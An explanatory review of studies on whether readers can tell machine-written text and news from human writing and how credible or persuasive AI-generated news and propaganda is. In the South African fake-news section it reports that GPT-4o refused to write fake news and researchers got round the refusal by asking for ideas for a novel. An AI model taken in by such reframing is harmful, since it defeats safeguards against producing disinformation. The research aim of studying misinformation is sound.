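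On the first slider, human-written and machine-written fragments got almost the same average score. Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.04. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human-written fragment would score higher than a randomly chosen machine-written one about 51% of the time. The six models' average scores ranged from 44 to 55, and the small open models did as well as GPT-4o.

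Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell machine-written fragments from human ones, but their design is poorly suited to showing this. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, because the main aim was to compare models. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text. The 95% range for d would then run from roughly −0.25 to 0.33. At the upper end, people would have a weak but real ability to tell the two apart, ranking a human fragment above a machine one 59% of the time.

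The reported test statistic (t = 0.87) fits a d of 0.04 only if several hundred judgments were of human text, which would narrow the range considerably. The total of 2,318 judgments also conflicts with the paper's report that 1,054 people each rated at least five fragments, which would give at least 5,270.

Testing whether readers can tell machine text from human text requires checking whether they score human text higher. An average score near 50 for machine text alone is not enough, because it could come from participants who leave the slider in the middle or from participants who are split between confident answers of "human" and "machine". For the same reason, the near-chance result that Loth and colleagues report for the human-written fragments alone cannot measure readers' ability to tell the two apart.

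People who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. This seems to contradict the main finding, because accuracy would not have correlated with familiarity if everyone had been guessing. But when nearly every text is machine-written, accuracy mostly reflects how often a person answers "machine", as with the suspicious reader in the table. People familiar with fake news may have scored higher because they were more suspicious.

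Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue. The median participant rated 12 fragments and three-quarters rated no more than 22, so the decline was measured only in an unusually persistent minority.

### Fake news about South Africa

Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, instead asked readers whether articles were true. They took ten real articles from South African outlets and had GPT-4o turn each into a fake with the same tone and length. GPT-4o refused direct requests for fake news, so they asked it for ideas for a novel. One real article reports a police commissioner's accusations against senior colleagues. The fake version keeps most of the text but adds unnamed insiders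 who suggest that he was bitter about being passed over for an appointment.

The 89 participants, 56 of them South African, rated all 20 articles from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"). Schlippe and colleagues report distances from the ideal rating, and the group averages below are calculated from those distances.

| Participants | Average rating of true articles | Average rating of fake articles |
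|---|---|---|
| South African | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| All | 3.27 | 3.37 |

Both groups found the fakes slightly more believable than the real news. The participants' ratings were an average of 2.06 points from the ideal, compared with 2 points if they had given every article a 3.

Schlippe and colleagues describe the South Africans as better at recognizing true news and worse at recognizing fakes. A difference in bias produces this pattern. South Africans gave higher ratings to both kinds of article, which brought them closer to the right answer for true articles and took them further from it for fakes. Schlippe and colleagues say the likely reason is higher trust. South Africans relied on local knowledge more often, but it gave no clear overall advantage. Some participants also compared articles with other news, and they did so about as often when they were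 wrong as when they were right.

The study used ten stories and mostly young participants, so the small preference for the fakes could easily disappear in another sample. It also provides little evidence about how well readers recognize machine authorship, because each fake was a human article with a few altered passages.

### Political posts

A larger study, which used political social media posts instead of news articles, found that readers had a modest ability to tell human writing from AI writing. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in November 2026, and its co-authors include Tiago Ventura, Lisa Singh and Sejin Paik of Georgetown University, according to a university announcement carried by Targeted News Service. According to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), 1,122 people in two experiments saw pairs of posts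 about the 2024 US presidential debate and chose the one they thought AI had probably written. The researchers drew the pairs from 696 human posts and 1,690 generated ones.

Participants chose correctly 58.6% of the time. Even if each person had judged only one pair, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Participants did better with posts from TikTok than with posts from X, and they tended to think negative posts were written by humans.

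The 58.6% score is not directly comparable with Brown and colleagues' 52%. When a reader knows that exactly one of two posts is machine-written, a habit of answering "human" has no effect, and comparing the posts makes the task easier. In the standard model of such choices, a reader who scores 58.6% on pairs would score about 56% on single texts, even without that habit. Posts are also short and personal, whereas news reports follow a house style that many writers share, and these differences could make machine-written posts easier or harder to detect.

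The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello, quoted in SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), objected that some of the "human" posts may have been machine-written. People could have used AI to write them, and he considers Botometer, the tool for identifying automated accounts, unreliable. Mislabeled posts would make readers seem less accurate than they are. If one "human" post in ten were machine-written, and readers could only guess on those pairs, their accuracy on the correctly labeled pairs would be 59.6%. Mislabeling on that scale would barely change the result, but the problem will grow as more people write with AI.

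### A review with scores from 28% to 100%

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize AI-generated text, images or voices. Ramos screened only the 1,200 records that the database ranked as most relevant, out of 22,541 search results. None of the 30 studies tested news articles. The closest material included social media posts, restaurant reviews and stories.

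Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but both extremes come from very small groups. Two poetry critics scored 100% by each identifying one AI-generated poem. Twenty university instructors recognized machine translations into Arabic 28% of the time. That figure covers only machine text, so a habit of answering "human" could make it this low even among people who can tell the difference.

Seventeen of the studies reported no convincing evidence that people did better than chance, six reported that people did do better, and the rest drew no explicit conclusion. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly above 50% by Ramos's calculation. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of 66% of narrative texts. The other came from a small study of women who chatted with either a person or a program. Those who knew in advance that their partner might be a program were right 85% of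 the time, and the others 52%.

The count of two makes readers look worse than the data warrant, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of people in a study and ignored how many texts each person judged. Calculated this way, the confidence interval for a panel of eight who are right half the time runs from about 22% to 78%, however many texts they read. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their interval still includes chance because it starts at about 33%. Counting every judgment as independent would make the intervals too narrow, since one person's answers resemble each other. A better analysis would account for differences between readers and between texts in the same model.

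Ramos did not calculate an overall average because the studies were too different. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* likewise describes earlier experiments as incomparable in almost every aspect, including genre, language, participants and models. The scores therefore do not cluster around one true value for human ability. A reader who can spot an AI-generated personal statement may be unable to tell whether a report on a council meeting is AI-generated.

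### Whether people really cannot tell

In the 2020 GPT-3 experiments, the average reader did little better than chance, if at all, at telling machine-written short news articles from human-written ones. The upper end of the confidence interval for accuracy was 54%, a fairly tight limit. Researchers and journalists often sum up these experiments by saying that people cannot tell machine-written text from human text, but the GPT-3 results support this only for the average reader and short news articles.

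Other studies set much looser limits on readers' true accuracy. In the news part of Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 test, 130 people judged five texts each. Those 650 judgments give a margin of error of almost 4 points, even if they were all independent. A score of 51% therefore could not rule out a true accuracy of 54%, so the test was too small to show that readers had no ability to detect machine-written news.

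Readers may also have a small ability to detect machine-written text that doesn't show up in tests with short texts. If every hundred words gives a reader some independent evidence, sensitivity should grow with the square root of the length. On that assumption, a reader with 52% accuracy at 200 words would reach only about 53% at 500 words, a change far too small for the second GPT-3 experiment to detect. The assumption is generous, because people skim long articles and forget details. Even in paragraphs of about a hundred words, Scarecrow's trained readers missed most self-contradictions.

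The choice of samples matters more for recent studies than for Brown and colleagues' study, in which a program selected texts by length. Loth and colleagues checked their generated texts for factual consistency so that participants would judge style rather than invented facts. This control is sensible, but it removes one of the most common faults of machine-written news. Schlippe and colleagues checked by hand that their fakes were plausible. The results of both studies apply to edited machine text, which is what a careful propagandist would publish. They may understate how often people would notice something wrong in the output of an automated site that nobody checks.

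Another common objection is that crowd workers may not read carefully, since they earn the same either way. Brown and colleagues' control allows a rough correction for this. If every mistake with the deliberately bad model came from people who were guessing, then 28% of answers were guesses, half of them right by luck. Removing the same share of guesses from the GPT-3 results raises accuracy only from 52% to about 53%, so random clicking explains very little of the low accuracy. But this correction does not account for people who read each article once and would have found an error on a second reading.

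Paying readers for correct answers might encourage that second reading. In *A moral Turing test*, participants who received a small bonus for each correct answer scored 64% with an older OpenAI model and 71% with a more advanced one. But they were judging justifications of moral choices, and there was no unpaid comparison group, so the effect of the bonus is unknown. The higher score for the more advanced model also shows that better models are not always harder to recognize, since a model can write better and still have a more recognizable style.

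A small average ability to detect machine text would not help much with any one article. The trusting reader from the first example answers "machine" for about 30% of machine texts and about 25% of human ones. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a machine wrote an article, an answer of "machine" should raise that probability to only about 55%.

A group can average near 50% even if a few of its readers are very good. If 5% of readers were right 90% of the time and everyone else guessed, the group would score 52%, which matches the result for GPT-3. An experiment with five texts per person could hardly identify the skilled readers. Among 130 readers, about eight would get all five right, and half of those would have guessed. With 25 texts each, only about one guesser in 500 would get 20 or more right, so the skilled readers would be easy to pick out and test again.

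## What skilled readers notice, and whether it can be taught

A near-chance average can hide a few skilled readers, so researchers have to give each person many texts to find them. They also have to try training the other readers to learn whether they can do as well. Several groups have done one or both, first with GPT-2 and later with chat models.

### Ten examples

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, had two groups of people judge excerpts from a set of 300. Half came from web pages and half from GPT-2 Large, with 50 for each of three decoding methods. Each generated excerpt continued a single token of real web text, so these were close to unconditional samples. Readers first saw 16 tokens and rated the excerpt as "definitely" or "possibly" written by a human or a machine. The excerpt then grew in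 steps to 192 tokens, and they could revise their answer at each step.

The first group were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Even with the full excerpt, they scored around 50%, and more than 70% of their "definitely" answers were "definitely human". The second group were 22 university students whose only guidance was going through ten example texts together beforehand. They scored 71.4%.

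The ten examples may not explain the whole difference. Some excerpts contained a hidden instruction to pick a particular answer. The students followed it 91.8% of the time and the paid workers 83%, so more of the workers were not reading carefully. The students may also have had more education or been more comfortable with English. Feedback alone does not seem to have been enough, since the interface told people after each excerpt whether they were right.

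Skill varied widely among the students. Ten of them judged at least 26 full-length excerpts each, and their scores ranged from 57.8% to 84.6%, a wider spread than chance would usually produce. Two randomly chosen readers agreed on only 59% of excerpts.

### Errors of meaning and word statistics

Ippolito and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same task. They started from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, and fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of labeled excerpts. The table compares the classifier with the students on 192-token excerpts. The last column gives results for a much simpler program that only counts how often each token occurs.

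| Decoding method | Students | BERT classifier | Token counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% | 79% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| Pure sampling | 71% | 79% | 59% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Truncation prevents many of the absurd statements that readers notice, but it also makes the model use common words too often. Suppose a word makes up 5% of human writing and 6% of a model's. In a 200-word passage, it would appear about 10 times in the human text and 12 times in the model's, and nobody reading for sense would notice the difference. A program can add up thousands of such small differences, and the token counts show that these were nearly enough to identify top-k text.

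The students' mistakes fit this account. They correctly identified a passage that called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital", but a fluent passage about the growth of art academies fooled them. When they mistook human writing for machine output, the cause was often damaged formatting left over from the web page.

Ippolito and colleagues describe a general trend in which people get better at detection and machines get worse as more unlikely words become available to the model. The students' score on pure sampling does not fit this trend. Pure sampling makes every word available, so they should have done best on it, but they scored 71%, compared with 77% on nucleus sampling. The two scores are based on only 87 and 74 judgments of generated text, so chance could easily account for the gap, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two methods as equally hard for people. The data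 support a contrast between top-k and the other two methods, but not a steady trend across all three.

A program can display statistical patterns that readers may miss. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR*, a tool that runs a small GPT-2 over a text and colors each word by its rank in the model's predictions. Words among the 10 most likely are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Human writing has red and purple scattered through it. GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns was almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple.

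Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on 35 students in a course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colors, took a short tutorial, and then judged five more with the colors. They had 90 seconds for each set of five. In each round, two texts came from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, one from the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for sports and election reports, and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colors to 72.3% with them. A student who always answered "machine" would have scored 60%, because three of the five texts in each round were machine-written. Some of the gain may have come from the tutorial and from practice, since the colored round always came second and no group did the second round without colors.

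The colors help only if the program that wrote the text favored likely words. Pure sampling would produce more red and purple, but also more of the nonsense that readers can catch unaided. How well the colors work also depends on the human writing used for comparison. When Ippolito and colleagues compared GPT-2's output with ordinary web pages, a classifier using rank counts much like GLTR's color bands was right only 52% to 53% of the time. Part of the contrast that Gehrmann and colleagues saw may therefore have come from comparing GPT-2 with newspapers, children's books and scientific abstracts. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that color-coding would keep working as generated text lost its statistical oddities.

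### Finding the sentence where the machine takes over

People often use a language model to continue text that a person began, and *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a game called Real or Fake Text. A player sees a passage one sentence at a time. The passage starts as human writing and may switch to machine output, which then continues to the end. The player has to stop at the first machine-written sentence. A correct stop earns five points, a late stop loses one point for each sentence of delay, and an early stop earns nothing.

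*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 21,646 rounds played by students in an artificial intelligence course, mostly with text from GPT-2. The ten-sentence passages came from news, stories, recipes and presidential speeches. Players found the exact boundary between human and model text 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 by chance. In some rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of a model's output. The switch should have been obvious, but players averaged only 2.75 points on these rounds, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard for the game.

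Players also chose a reason for each decision. They scored highest, averaging 2.5 to 2.6 points, when they said a sentence broke common sense, was irrelevant, or contradicted an earlier sentence. They scored lowest, averaging 1.78, when they cited bad grammar, and also did poorly when they chose "generic". Recipes were slightly easier to judge than news or stories. A recipe begins with a list of ingredients, so readers can spot machine text when a later step calls for cream that is not on the list. Common-sense errors made up 26% of the stated reasons for recipes but only 10% for news.

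GPT-2's news sentences introduced fewer new names of people, places and organizations than real ones did. Players missed this clue, and the sentences they picked as machine-written had about as many new names as the rest.

Players in one section of the course improved over time. They earned extra credit in proportion to their scores and received a detailed guide to the errors that models make. Players in the other section earned extra credit just for playing and did not improve. The difference could be due to the guide, the incentive, or both. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score, though keen students are also more likely to read guides.

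### Rules of thumb that mislead

Untrained readers judge text by shared ideas about how machines write, and many of these ideas are wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short personal profiles from job, dating and home-rental sites. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50% to 52%. It was 51.6% when participants were paid for right answers and 51.2% when they saw the right answer after each judgment.

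Jakesch and colleagues then compared the features that made people answer "AI" with those that were actually more common in generated profiles.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on readers | What it actually indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | More likely to answer "AI" | AI |
| Repetition | More likely to answer "AI" | AI |
| Grammatical errors | More likely to answer "AI" | A human |
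| Long words or rare word pairs | More likely to answer "AI" | A human |
| "I" and "my" | More likely to answer "human" | Neither |
| Mentions of family | More likely to answer "human" | Neither |

The good clues and the bad ones roughly canceled out. Still, the profiles contained usable evidence: a simple rule that called a profile machine-written if separate raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. A single reader would probably do somewhat worse, because the rule pooled the opinions of two or three people.

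Mistakes that readers share are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which generated profiles people would mistake for human-written ones, then selected those profiles. New participants called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written.

Feedback worked better in a later experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about a hundred words. Each pair contained two continuations of the same text, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o. People who learned the right answer after each pair scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group, more than doubling over a session,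 while the other group did not improve.

Without feedback, people were least accurate when they felt most certain, doing worse than chance. One reason may be that they expected human writing to be easier to read. Their odds of being right were almost eight times higher when they found the human passage more readable. With feedback, the ratio was about three, so participants had partly unlearned the assumption.

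Jakesch and colleagues found no such benefit, and Clark and colleagues' brief training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text to only 55%. Differences between the models may explain the conflicting results. Feedback can teach readers only what the texts have in common, and GPT-4o, like other chat models, produces patterns that recur across subjects. Comparing two passages side by side also makes those patterns easier to see. Milička and colleagues did not test whether the skill lasted beyond the session or carried over to another model.

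### Editors who work with chatbots

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the most striking evidence of skill. The researchers collected 150 articles of under about a thousand words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and the *New York Times*. A model then wrote a counterpart to each article from the same title and subtitle. The articles came in five batches of 60, with a different source for the machine-written half of each: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, o1-pro (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers), and o1-pro with instructions to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. Readers earned $2 per article and had to explain each decision in a paragraph.

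Four readers who seldom used language models, or did not use them for writing, judged the first batch. They recognized 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also flagged about half of the human ones as machine-written, so their accuracy was roughly 52%. Five others, mostly editors, proofreaders and writers who worked with chatbots daily or weekly, recognized 92.7% and flagged 3.3% of the human articles. These five then judged the other four batches. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, a text by o1-pro that they took for human.

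The five experts' majority vote was more accurate than their individual judgments, which were right about 91% of the time. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. If each is right only 52% of the time, voting raises that to just 54%. The other experts outvoted one who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and who recognized only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones.

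The way Russell and colleagues chose their experts does not support the suggestion in the study's title that anyone who often writes with ChatGPT has this ability. One expert had stood out in the original group of five readers. To find more, the researchers recruited ten professional writers and editors who often used language models. The recruits first had to correctly judge at least four of five articles that most of the original readers had gotten wrong, and then score 90% on the full first batch. Experience with chatbots seems to help, but only four of the ten passed both stages. The experts' high scores on the first batch are partly a result of this selection, so the other 240 articles are a fairer test. The experts' majority vote made its only error on those articles.

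The result is compatible with the near-chance scores in experiments with ordinary readers. Russell and colleagues sought the upper limit of human ability, whereas Brown and colleagues measured an average, and the four inexperienced readers scored about the same as GPT-3's readers had. The articles Russell and colleagues used were also several times longer than the passages in many earlier tests, and chat models have a more recognizable style than GPT-3 did. Using AI often may not be enough, since Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used it and how well they recognized it. One of the four inexperienced readers used chatbots daily, but not for writing. Editing a model's prose gives people practice in reading it closely and changing what sounds wrong, which they don't get from asking it questions.

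Expertise in a subject does not reliably help readers detect machine-written text either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites one study in which peer reviewers in computing did not do significantly better than chance on research abstracts, and another in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which experienced teachers did somewhat better with well-written essays but failed with weak ones, apparently because they did not expect a machine to write badly.

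The table lists the six most common kinds of clue in the experts' explanations and the share of all explanations that mention each.

| Clue | Share of explanations | Signs of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also"; examples always in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No errors or irregularities |
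| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, predictable writing without humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds alike, and like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

The inexperienced readers also mentioned vocabulary, but they suspected any unusual word, while the experts knew which words models overuse. The inexperienced readers also suspected any neutral tone, which is a poor clue in news articles. Each expert had different strengths. Only one noticed that the models kept reusing the same names for people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another concentrated on whether quotations sounded like speech. People cannot always say what drove a judgment, so the list is more reliable as a record of what experts look for than as an explanation of why they were right.

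### From contradictions to style

Readers judging GPT-2 text did best when they looked for sentences that contradicted each other or broke common sense, and finding a text "generic" was a weak reason to suspect it. By 2025, bland and formulaic writing had become one of the experts' main clues, and Russell and colleagues found that factual accuracy played no significant part in their decisions. A plausible explanation is that better models make fewer errors that a reader can see without looking anything up, while training them to answer people gives their prose consistent patterns.

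Those habits differ between models and change over time. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared essays that six models produced for a 2024 study with essays from six mostly newer models given the same prompts. The style of the whole group had shifted between 2024 and 2026, but each model also had its own profile, which they liken to an idiolect, an individual's personal way of speaking. In the 2026 group, the frequency of contractions ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. A reader who treats "don't" as a sign of a human writer would do reasonably well with one of these models and badly with another.

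Other work finds that all models write in much the same way. The two findings are compatible, because models can share traits that distinguish them from people and still differ from each other. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a survey of 44 studies in which machine text tended to be more formal than human text and less varied in vocabulary, but only 15 of those studies included more than one model family. Much of what researchers have called AI style may be specific to ChatGPT.

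In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 current models write stories, opinion pieces and news articles, then asked other models to name the source of each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its explanations for news articles, and those of Gemini 4 Argon, describe three styles. GPT models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence and avoid inventing specifics. Claude models give speakers polished, quotable lines and often end on a quotation. Gemini models use dramatic adjectives and give invented people common names.

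These descriptions come from programs, and nobody has shown that a person could use them as successfully. The models also received only a topic and a length for each news article, so they had no reporting and had to invent sources or stay vague. They might do less of both if the prompt included a reporter's notes. The programs have limits too. Opus 5.5 named the right company for only 20% of the texts from the other eight developers, and it could not name the exact model behind any text from the 24 models released in 2026.

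Some real differences in style are of little use to a reader judging a single article. According to Open Forum's *All the slop that's fit to print*, researchers at Charles Darwin University had Gemini write counterparts to 150 newspaper articles. The journalists used more verbs and varied the length of their sentences and paragraphs more than Gemini did, while Gemini used more nouns. These differences are averages across all the articles, and a single short news report may have uniform paragraphs because of the newspaper's house style.

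### What a news reader can still use

The readers in these experiments judged text from models released by the end of 2024, so lists of telltale words are already somewhat out of date. Human writers use these words too. When Russell and colleagues' experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial". A model can also avoid such words if prompted to. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations for the disguised o1-pro articles, compared with 57% for the ordinary ones, but as a group they still recognized every disguised article from other clues.

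Quotations and named details are more promising clues in news. In a real report, speakers usually sound different from one another and from the reporter, and the reporter quotes fragments when the full sentence was awkward. Readers have reason to suspect an article that quotes several experts from unnamed institutions who all speak in finished paragraphs, or a long article about a local event with hardly any names or places. These signs aren't proof, since press releases also contain polished quotations and reporters sometimes must protect their sources.

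Even skilled readers should be cautious about judging a single article. On average, the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study recognized 87% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of human-written ones. If one article in ten were machine-written, a reader with those rates would be wrong about more than a third of the articles they flagged.

Another advantage of names and quotations is that readers can check them. A quotation from a professor whom the university has never employed is unreliable whether a person or a program made it up, while one that the professor confirms is sound even if a program wrote the rest of the article. By checking the source and the facts, readers can therefore learn whether to believe an article, but often not who wrote it.

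In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers judged the truth of machine-written texts more accurately than their origin. They recognized the true texts as machine-written 44.6% of the time and the fake ones 58.6% of the time, but they correctly judged whether the texts were true in 65.8% and 75.1% of cases, respectively. They may have treated falsehood as a sign of machine writing. That habit would have helped them detect GPT-2's text, but it leads them to attribute an accurate machine-written report to a person.

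A text may have more than one author. Desai and colleagues separate the person or program that supplied a text's ideas from the one that wrote its prose. For example, a reporter might supply the facts by taking notes at a council meeting, then have a chatbot write the article from them. The stylistic clues would all correctly point to a machine, but the account of the meeting could still be accurate.

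## Experiments on whether readers believe machine-written news

Readers may believe an article even if they recognize that a machine wrote it, or doubt it even if they don't. Researchers who study belief therefore ask readers whether an article seems trustworthy or accurate, whether they agree with its main claim, or whether they would share it. Answers to these questions can differ even for the same article.

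### Trust in rewritten news

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues tested the largest GROVER model by having crowd workers rate four kinds of article. People had written two kinds, news from reputable sites and propaganda from known propaganda sites. GROVER generated the other two from each human article's source, date, authors and headline, and then generated new headlines for its propaganda. Three workers rated each article on scales from 1 to 3, and there were 100 articles of each kind.

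Readers rated GROVER's ordinary news lower than human-written news, but rated its propaganda higher than the human-written originals. GROVER's propaganda had an average trustworthiness score of 2.42, compared with 2.19 for the originals. The difference is about 12% of the scale's range and larger than chance would usually produce.

The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this question mostly measures style. GROVER was trained on articles from thousands of news sites, so it probably made the propaganda sound more like conventional news. Its articles also matched their headlines less closely than the human propaganda did, scoring 2.64 for consistency against 2.85. GROVER may therefore have gained some of the extra trust by softening or leaving out claims. The experiment is good evidence that a model could make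 propaganda look more respectable, but weaker evidence that readers believed it.

Rewriting can also raise trust in ordinary news. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz, 2026) used language models to change liberal news headlines and showed the results to conservative readers. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no effect. When the models reframed the headlines more thoroughly, conservatives found them more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the new versions.

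Feroz also ran both experiments on simulated readers, using six OpenAI models up to GPT-5. The synonyms had a clear effect on the simulated readers, although they had made no difference to people. Such simulations are cheap, but this result is a reason not to rely on them in place of human readers.

### Hand-picked and unselected stories

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Miles McCain studied how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories while OpenAI was deciding whether to release the full model. Their results appear in OpenAI's report on that decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In the first experiments, three sizes of GPT-2 continued a *New York Times* article from its opening one or two paragraphs. Each model wrote 20 versions, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable.

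Readers called the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. One story by the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

The researchers kept three or four stories out of 20, discarding at least 80% of the output. The percentages therefore show what a person could achieve by selecting from GPT-2's output. Someone could realistically write a single piece of propaganda this way, but not fill a website automatically. Selection also makes weak and strong models look more alike.

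Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without selecting which stories to use. OpenAI used each model to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

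| Model | Average credibility of unselected stories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The midpoint of the scale is 5.5, so readers leaned slightly toward believing even the smallest model's stories. The two larger models did not differ significantly. The largest seemed to have an advantage mainly in its best stories, since 19 of its 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the second-largest model. Chance could easily explain a gap that small.

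Comparing these scores with the 66% and 75% doesn't show exactly how much the selection helped, because the scales differ and the follow-up gave no score for the real article. Kreps and McCain also ran the surveys for the three models one after another, starting with the smallest, so the groups of readers may have differed.

When readers explained their answers, many said they could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. Others noticed errors or missing sources but still called the story credible because the events seemed plausible, including one who wrote that it "sounds like something Trump would let happen".

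Solaiman and colleagues attribute the small differences between models partly to readers' habit of explaining errors away. The larger models improved most in perceived accuracy, but accuracy mattered less to readers than whether the story was believable. A reader may therefore accept a story that fits their expectations despite a contradiction that would show a careful reader that a machine wrote it.

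### Changing people's minds

Readers can find a story credible without changing their opinions. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found that reading GPT-2's stories had little effect on people's views on foreign policy, although party loyalty affected how credible they found a story. Later experiments with propaganda, however, found large effects on agreement with specific claims.

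*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) tested articles from a real propaganda campaign on 880 American adults. The articles came from DC Weekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site switched from copying other outlets' stories to rewriting them with a language model, identified as GPT-3 in a note left in one article. The researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it.

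Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the website about equally credible, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely.

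That margin accounts for the limited number of readers but not for the choice of articles. With ten articles from each period, a few unusually convincing ones could hide a real difference, and the two sets covered different events. The model was also rewriting existing stories, so Wack and colleagues tested whether a machine can repackage propaganda without weakening it, not whether it can generate a new, persuasive falsehood.

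For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, then used it to generate three new articles.

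Each participant first said how much they agreed with the main claims on four of the topics without reading anything about them. They then read articles on the other two and answered the same question. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| What participants had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
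| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts and only the best of three articles | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the originals. After a person read all 18 GPT-3 articles and removed the two that did not make the intended claim, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Better prompts had a similar effect. Because the originals contained typing and grammar mistakes, Goldstein and colleagues corrected the example articles in the prompts and stated the main claim in plain English.

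The 52.7% in the last row is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues chose the article on each topic that had persuaded the most participants, then used the same participants to measure its effect. If they spread the readings evenly over the originals and both sets of GPT-3 articles, about 390 people read each one. Even if three articles were equally persuasive, the highest of their three results would be about two points too high by luck. A fair test would use different readers to choose the articles and to measure their effect.

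Readers were also more likely to agree with an article's claim than to trust the article. Only 38.7% found the original propaganda trustworthy, and the share was at least as high for GPT-3's articles. Some people evidently accepted a claim from an article they did not fully trust, perhaps because they had no other information about the claim.

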